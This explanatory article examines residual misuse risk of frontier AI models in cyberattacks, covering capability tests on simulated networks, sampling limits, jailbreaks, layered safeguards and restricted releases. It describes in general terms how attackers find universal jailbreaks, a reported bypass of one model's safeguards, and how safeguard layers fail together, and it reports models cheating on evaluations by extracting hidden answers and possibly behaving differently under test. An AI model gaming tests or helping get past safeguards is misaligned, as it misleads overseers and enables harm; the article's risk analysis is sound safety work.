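# Residual misuse risk of frontier AI models after safety testing

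## What does "residual misuse risk" mean?

Residual misuse risk is the harm expected from misuse of a released AI model with its safeguards in place, beyond the harm that would have happened without the model. The term is used mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test new models for dangerous abilities before release and add safeguards that make misuse harder, including training the model to refuse, filters, identity checks and account bans. Some chance of serious harm still remains. An attack on power, water, hospitals or communications is one of the worst cases that developers plan for.

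In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model on simulated break-ins, adds safeguards and releases it to the public. Seven months later, a man with a grudge and moderate computer skills uses it to attack the water utility of a town of 80,000. Many of his questions are ones a network administrator might ask, and the model gives him useful answers. He gets into the computers that run the pumps and shuts the pumps off, and residents have to boil their water for four days. Nobody at the company lied, and the tests ran as planned. It is unclear how much of the damage to attribute to the model. Without it, the man might have failed, or he might have got in anyway, since people attacked utilities before such models existed.

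Residual misuse risk is the expected harm that a model adds through misuse despite its safeguards. This harm comes on top of the baseline risk, which is the expected harm from a kind of attack if the model did not exist. Uplift is the increase in the number, success rate or harm of attacks that comes from using the model. The risk before safeguards is the expected harm that this uplift would add if the company released the model with no protection, and the residual risk is the part that the safeguards fail to remove.

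Some invented figures for attacks on water utilities illustrate the differences. Expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a successful attack. That last figure is $5 million in every case.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected successes | Expected annual harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
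| No such model | 100 | 2% | 2 | $10 million | none |
| Model without safeguards | 150 | 4% | 6 | $30 million | $20 million |
| Model with safeguards | 120 | 2.5% | 3 | $15 million | $5 million |

The baseline risk is $10 million a year, the risk before safeguards is $20 million and the residual misuse risk is $5 million. The unprotected model's uplift is 50 more attempts and a doubled success rate. A model could also increase the harm from each success, but the example leaves this out. After the release, an investigator would see about three successful attacks a year but couldn't tell which of them the model made possible. Counting incidents does not measure residual risk, because residual risk is the difference between the actual world and a world without the model, which nobody can observe.

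The estimate of added harm also depends on the baseline. One baseline removes only the model being assessed, so attackers can still use every other model on the market. Google DeepMind instead compares against a world without generative AI. If attackers without any AI would have succeeded once a year, the same three attacks represent $10 million of added harm against DeepMind's baseline and $5 million against the first. Under the first baseline, several companies could each truthfully report that their model added little harm beyond what their rivals' models already made possible, while the total kept rising.

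### The steps before release

The research organisation METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies on severe risks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting a release, so the sequence that follows is common but not universal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because its cyber abilities are unusually strong.

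The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, against what, and how. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, advises developers to write out the steps an attacker must take, state what skills and tools they assume the attacker has, and look for the steps where attackers now get stuck. Tests should focus on those bottlenecks, because a model's help would matter most there. For the water utility, one bottleneck might be getting from the office network to the pump controls.

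The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used automated benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days". In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

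The developer compares such results with a threshold it set in advance. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber, High and Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra did, the first of its models to do so.

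OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains these levels, requires sufficient safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, trained the model to refuse more reliably, ran classifiers alongside the refusals and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then tested the result with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. On a set of cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI selected, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. This rate does not measure the share of real attackers the whole system would stop.

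At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends what safeguards a model needs. These must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met this standard, but its announcement of that judgment gave no figure for the remaining risk. With the release, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports its tests and their results. Six days later, OpenAI amended the section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to tests for misuse.

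### What good faith adds

A developer acts in good faith if it tries to find the danger and does not hide what it finds. This helps outsiders see where the testing was weak. In the running notes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it may well have been right. But readers learned of the gap only because the company chose to report it, and they could not tell from the report how much ability the tests had missed.

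If misuse of a model leaves a town without water, the developer's good intentions do not reduce the harm. Testing in good faith also does not show how much harm misuse could do at most. To work that out, the developer would need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how much harm the worst successes would do. A sincere search for dangerous behaviour can provide at most part of this information.

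*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a related criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. The paper objects that the AI versions treat a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at release. In aerospace, by contrast, confidence comes from engineering decisions throughout an aircraft's development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. The comparison is somewhat harsh on AI developers, who cannot work out a model's abilities from its design as an engineer can work out the strength of a wing. But that difficulty makes it even harder to infer that a model is safe because testing found no problems.

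### How the companies define dangerous cyber capability

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three companies, which are paraphrased below.

| Company and date of policy | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
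| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | With tools, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or it devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 (September 2025) | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
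| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold |

Anthropic's entry is blank because version 3.0 of its policy dropped the cyber category. The previous version, 2.2, named the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as a possible serious risk, but did not specify a threshold or the safeguards it would require. Comparisons made before version 3.0, including the Frontier Model Forum's, list the old wording as a threshold. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently on July 8, 2026, with version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its notes on the first three revisions list changes including a new threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but none on cyber.

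Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, but it no longer commits to letting a given result trigger safeguards. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic commits to quantifying the risk across all its deployed models. In principle, that is closer to residual misuse risk than any capability threshold could be, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed threshold for checking the company's decisions on cyber.

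OpenAI's definitions are older but were still in use in the autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its framework, but two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra by the 2025 wording. Anterola and colleagues used the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework in their July 2026 comparison.

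They find that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, and that neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. However, OpenAI's definition is based on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on the harm that would follow. A model can therefore meet the first without meeting the second, as might happen with a capable model that only a few vetted people can use. The distinction is not clean, because the Frontier Model Forum classes Google DeepMind's wording as a capability threshold too.

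### The legal yardstick

Unlike the threshold wordings, two state laws give a figure for harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, define a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that explains how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 includes the California definition in its own definition of "systemic" risk.

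SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, whereas expected annual harm is a sum over all incidents. Three hundred attacks on water utilities at $5 million each would cost $1.5 billion in total, but each would fall far below the law's $1 billion threshold. A 1 in 200 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack has an expected harm of $5 million, the same as the residual risk in the example above, which came from one additional small attack a year. Reporting residual risk only as an average therefore omits the size of individual incidents, which the legal definition depends on.

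### Why a capability threshold is not a measure of risk

Developers use capability thresholds largely because they can test for them. The Frontier Model Forum places these thresholds between limits on training computing power and limits on risk itself. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Limits on risk address the danger directly but are hard to apply because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Forum calls them a proxy.

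In the water example, a model's ability mostly affects the chance of success. The number of attempts also depends on who can get the model, and the harm depends on the target, such as whether the utility's staff can run the pumps by hand. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the estimated harm by a factor for the release condition, which is who can use the model and how. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1 and restricted access as less. Open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, can count as more than 1 because users can remove the safeguards. The same model with the same test scores therefore carries a different risk under each condition. Anterola and colleagues have so far assumed the sizes of these factors, but their ranking of the release conditions is hard to dispute.

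So a more capable model can have less residual risk than a weaker one. Suppose a developer restricts a model above the capability threshold so tightly that it adds only $5 million a year in expected harm. A weaker model just below the threshold, which its developer released without safeguards because no rule required them, might add $8 million.

The thresholds also leave out some attackers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that most frameworks focus on help to people with little skill and generally do not discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use a model, although these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Residual risk also depends on defenders. A model that can find flaws in a utility's software can help the utility fix them, but testing the model alone cannot show whether the utility will do so before someone else exploits them.

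## What can testing before release show, and what can it miss?

A successful capability test establishes a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has at least that much ability when given the same tools and computing budget against a similar target. A failed test shows less, because the model may have failed for a reason that a real attacker could remove. In February 2026 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Krueger alongside Anthropic's admission that month that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced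 state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

Krueger's statement is a little too strong for weak models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed fewer than two of the 32 steps in the simulation described below, and testers could reasonably conclude that it would not complete such an attack alone. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a template for safety cases based on this kind of inability. By the summer of 2026, the leading models did too well for their developers to use that argument, at least for attacks on weakly defended networks.

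### A simulated corporate break-in

AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can try attacks safely and score them, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, this range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and works alone until it finishes or reaches its limit, usually 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

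AISI also runs shorter exercises in which a model must find a weakness and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But they test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together.

Anterola and colleagues collected results on the range from Folkerts and colleagues (2026), AISI's later evaluation of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI. The table below adds AISI's first result for Mythos Preview and a result for Claude Opus 5. The last column gives the true completion rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming independent attempts.

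| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens only) | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
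| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | not reported | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | not reported | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, a blog post that quotes AISI's findings from Anthropic's system card. AISI judged that Opus 5, Mythos Preview and the newer Mythos 5 performed comparably. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. With completions already at eight in ten, the range can do little to distinguish the strongest models. Open-weight models were further behind. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.5 had.

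Full completions rose from none to most attempts within about five months, but ability need not have risen as sharply. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain in which every step must succeed, so the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. A model with a 90% chance at each of 32 steps would finish about 3% of the time. At 95% it would finish 19% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate the effect. A modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does, and earlier scores of zero do little to predict the change. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually and was a better early sign.

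### What ten attempts can show

Two successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three completions for GPT-5.5 instead of two, a difference that chance easily explains. Chance could also explain the gap between six completions for Mythos Preview and eight for Opus 5.

A model that fails every attempt in a small test may still be able to complete the task. Anterola and colleagues list the completion rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but ten failures are too few to support that figure. A model with a true completion rate of 25% would fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures and no successes.

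The evidence on Opus 4.5 is even thinner than its 15 attempts suggest. In AISI's April report, only five of the model's runs continued to 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested had finished the range on fewer than 30 million tokens. The shorter runs therefore had almost no chance of success, whatever the model's ability. Its average of 11 steps is better evidence that it was far from finishing.

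Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should add safeguards when the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's completion rate on the range is above zero. They want to keep the decision from depending on a single noisy run. But with the exact interval they use, one success is enough to raise the lower end above zero (to about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so the decision would still depend on a single run. A rule that required the lower end to exceed 5% would need three successes in ten. They avoid such a threshold because any particular value above zero is harder to defend than zero itself, which is a fair concern.

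Small samples are a bigger problem in tests of safeguards, where failures are rare and the number of users is large. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 hostile requests, chosen at random from the kind that real users send, and the model refuses them all. If the safeguards failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, so the true failure rate could still be near 0.3%. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

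If users then send ten million hostile requests, a model with a failure rate of 0.3% would give useful answers to 30,000 of them. Most of those answers would not lead to a completed attack, and the true failure rate may be far lower than 0.3%, or even zero. But to bring the upper limit down to one expected failure in ten million requests, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

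### Attackers do not sample at random

Even this calculation overstates how well the safeguards work, because it assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that each request has the same fixed chance of getting through. Attackers adapt their requests by dropping what fails and by reusing and sharing what works.

Suppose only one phrasing in ten million defeats a model's safeguards. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it, and the tester would report a failure rate near zero. But someone who searched for that phrasing and found it could keep using it, and the safeguards would fail almost every time. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automates this kind of search. It generates "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems.

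Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each try has a 1% chance of success, and the tries are independent, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success. A red team, which deliberately looks for weaknesses, imitates such attackers better than a random sample does. But it can do only a limited search before release, while outsiders can keep searching for as long as the model is available.

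### Larger computing budgets

Every test of an AI agent has a cutoff, and the cutoff affects the score. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the tokens used per attempt adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run on its corporate cyber range at 10 million tokens, none of the 2026 models would have completed it.

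If a model's score is still rising when a test ends, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

The token budget can change how dangerous a model appears. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the leading models' horizon on AISI's shorter cyber tasks was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI uses the smaller budget to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Even with that budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The test had no harder tasks, so it could not show the limit of the model's ability.

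A serious attacker could afford the larger budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost around $10 each on average. A run of 100 million tokens on the corporate range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Evaluators pay more in total because estimating a success rate takes many tasks and repeated attempts, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

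More computing does not help on every task. On a test of health questions, every model AISI tried stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code to see whether it does what was intended. Many hacking tasks allow this kind of checking.

### Other tools and later versions

A model needs software that lets it run commands, store notes and return to a task before it can act on a network. AISI used a simple version of this software to measure time horizons and acknowledges that stronger software would raise the scores. In its comparison of open-weight models, AISI did not tune the set-up to each model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who use a model for months will try set-ups that testers did not have time to try or that did not exist at release.

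The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that gains in capability increasingly come from systems that combine models, tools and operating environments. Such a system can include more than one model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy institute RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress another model had already made against a target. A developer that tests its own model alone, on a fresh target each time, would not measure this advantage.

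The model itself can also change. The first version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in three of ten attempts and never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". A newer version completed the corporate range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With so few attempts, the improvement on the corporate range could be partly luck, but the newer version also completed a range that the first never had. A test before release covers only the version tested, so the developer has to repeat it if the version people use changes.

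### Routes that nobody tested

Whichever attacks testers choose to simulate, they leave something out. AISI's corporate range begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it does not measure how well a model could help someone get in. Anterola and colleagues treat entry differently from the rest of an attack, because an attacker needs only one route to work. If each route independently succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who tries two gets in 19% of the time, and one who tries ten gets in 65% of the time. A tester who examined only one route would report 10%, which understates the risk when several are available.

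A failure early in a test can also hide what the model could have done later. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its ability with the industrial part.

Test results also depend on assumptions about the person using the model. Zhang objects that developers often leave these implicit or inconsistent and proposes that they specify six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Even three levels per attribute would give 729 combinations. Many would be unrealistic, but no developer could test all the others. A test built around a novice with one free afternoon shows little about what a team could do in six months, and readers cannot tell which case a result covers unless the developer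 states it.

In most simulations, the designers plant the weaknesses themselves, so attack routes that nobody knows about yet are missing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not found, including one in a widely used database system. Such a test is closer to what an attacker would do, but it covers only the products that the testers selected.

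A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI cites findings of such awareness as a reason for caution.

### Where tests overstate the danger

Most of the gaps so far make a model look safer than it is, but tests can also make it look more dangerous, because simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI's ranges had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks that the attacker has already entered. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI and RAND want future tests to include active defenders.

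Irregular's results for Astra suggest that defences still make a difference. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. In a separate set of shorter exercises, Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for the older model, but only 52% in evasion, against 51%. If this pattern holds outside the tests, a high score on an unmonitored network would overstate how well Astra could attack a monitored one.

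Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own expert assessments, however, the same model took full control of a hardened operating system. The two evaluators may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened". In any case, a success in one set of tests is stronger evidence of a model's abilities than a failure in another, because Astra's failures in Irregular's tests set no upper limit on what it could do elsewhere.

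When a model cheats on a test, its score can overstate or understate its ability. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on long software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability as about 11 hours (interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher estimate is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks to give reliable measurements. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would have removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

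Neither way of counting is clearly right for misuse. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not shown that it can do the task, so counting this as success overstates its skill. But an attacker might want a model that can get into files that were supposed to be out of reach, and a score of zero hides that ability.

### From test results to real-world risk

Even if a developer could correct for all of this and knew exactly how often its model would complete a given attack on a given network, it would have only one of the figures needed to calculate expected annual harm. It would also have no baseline to compare that figure with. According to Zhang's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, cautions that shared baselines are often hard to establish.

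Officials at the UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are trying out frontier models in government cyber defence. Their paper *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) also cautions that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of the real world.

The size of the gap depends on the target. Results from AISI's corporate range probably overstate how easily a model could break into a bank with a security team on duty at all hours. The water utility in the earlier example might have an old office network that nobody watches at night. The results may be fairly accurate for that network, but they do not show what the intruder could do to the pumps.

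## How far do safeguards reduce misuse after release?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still intervene each time someone uses it, by refusing a request, cutting off an answer, closing an account or withdrawing the model. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards, developers typically combine several such measures, each of which has known weaknesses.

### What each layer stops

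Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, either by showing it examples or by rewarding it for declining. The model then refuses plain requests for harmful help, but it keeps the underlying ability, which an unusual prompt can still bring out. Removing the ability would protect better, and developers can try to do this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. But in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never learned how software fails would be poor at repairing it.

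Input and output filters work outside the model. Most are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check the request and the answer and can stop the answer while the model is still writing it. A filter can therefore catch a harmful answer after refusal training has failed. Some filters, called probes, use the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. Probes take little computing power to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

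Identity checks and account bans apply to people, and they matter most against attackers who keep trying. The earlier attacker has a 1% chance of success on each try and a 63% chance over 100 tries. If each blocked attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 62%. Bans therefore do little unless identity checks keep banned users from returning under other names.

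Developers can monitor for patterns across many conversations. The man in the water example might ask questions over several weeks, each ordinary by itself, and only a review of the whole series would show that they all concern one utility's network. To do this, a developer has to keep records, which reduces users' privacy to some extent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention period for two Anthropic models released in June 2026. Monitoring also takes time, especially when people have to review what the software flags, so it is better suited to ending a long campaign than to stopping an attack that takes one afternoon.

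### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Refusals, filters and monitoring all depend on telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, and in cybersecurity the wording of a request often doesn't show which it is. A utility may hire a red team to break into its own network, and the team will ask a model much the same things as a criminal would. In a post on the safeguards of Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, Anthropic attributes the difference to who is doing the work and under what authority. A filter that reads only the text of a request doesn't have this information.

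Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotage of power or water processes, ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, security assessments of industrial controls | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
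| Benign | Network administration, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow |

In the water example, the questions about network administration are benign under this scheme, so the filters should let them through whoever asks. Help with breaking into the pump controls would be high-risk, and help with sabotaging the pumps would be prohibited. The filters would therefore act mainly on the later steps, where the man's purpose starts to show. They would also block an engineer at the utility who wanted to check the same controls for weaknesses.

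Hostile requests are also rare, which makes them harder to separate from legitimate ones. Suppose one cyber request in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Only about 1% of the blocked requests would be hostile, so the developer could not sensibly ban everyone the filter blocked.

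*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It loosened the classifiers in some respects for the next version, Fable 5.1. That model's *System Card* (2026) reports that they blocked fewer legitimate requests by mistake than Fable 5's had at launch, and that they let all users look for flaws in source code.

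### Layers that fail together

Suppose a developer has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of hostile requests. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of hostile requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get through all three. If requests that pass the first layer instead have a 50% chance of passing each of the others, 2.5% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) get through, which is 25 times as many.

Testing safeguard layers one at a time can't show whether they fail independently or share a weakness. For example, suppose four-fifths of hostile requests are blatant and every layer catches them, while the rest are disguised and have a 50% chance of getting past each layer. Each layer tested alone would miss 10% of hostile requests, but all of those would be disguised requests, which the next layer is also bad at catching. Three such layers would let through 2.5% of hostile requests, and a fourth with the same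 weakness would only halve that, to 1.25%. If the layers failed independently, a fourth would cut the share tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%.

Safeguards are more likely to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. Refusal training and a text filter both respond to wording, and the developer may have trained them on similar examples, so a prompt that defeats one has a fair chance of defeating the other. An identity check relies on different evidence, so a developer with two good text filters may gain more by adding a mediocre identity check than a third filter.

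The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both one at a time and together. In this example, only the combined test could distinguish 0.1% from 2.5%. Even that test gives only a rate for the requests it included, and turning that rate into an estimate of risk takes several more steps.

### Repairing a weakness

When someone finds a way past a model's safeguards, the developer can try to block it. Anthropic had to do this within days of releasing Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, but it could not reliably check nationality in real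 time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier and restored public access on July 1. It reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks techniques that nobody has reported. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. During the 19 days it took to restore access, the withdrawal of the model, not the new classifier, kept people from using the weakness.

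Anthropic considers the bypass minor because it opened up only routine defensive work. The company distinguishes such cases from narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. In an attack with many steps, a jailbreak that helps with only one still leaves the attacker to manage the rest. Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none at the end of June. That is considerably stronger evidence than a random sample of requests would give. Still, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

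### Who can use the model

The release condition determines which of these layers a developer can use at all.

| Release condition | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Restrict, monitor or switch off the model | Insiders and theft |
| Vetted access | Approved people and organisations | Filter more loosely, monitor, revoke access | Dishonest members and hijacked accounts |
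| Public access | Anyone who can open an account | Refuse, filter, monitor, ban, repair | Jailbreaks and repeat accounts |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Almost nothing | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |

A developer can also give customers a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. This removes most opportunities for a jailbreak, but customers also lose most of the usefulness of a general-purpose model.

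Developers can offer the same model to different users under different conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) similarly sets out three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a version for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI intended this last version to be more permissive than the ordinary model, but not much more capable.

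### Project Glasswing and the programmes that followed

In the best-known restricted release, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similarly capable model.

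OpenAI gave access to a wider group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches a week later, reporting that OpenAI was trying to make its tools broadly available for defensive work while keeping malicious users out. Wider access helps more defenders, but each additional member increases the chance that OpenAI admits the wrong person or that someone steals an account. To guard against account theft, OpenAI requires individual members who use its most permissive models to have phishing-resistant logins.

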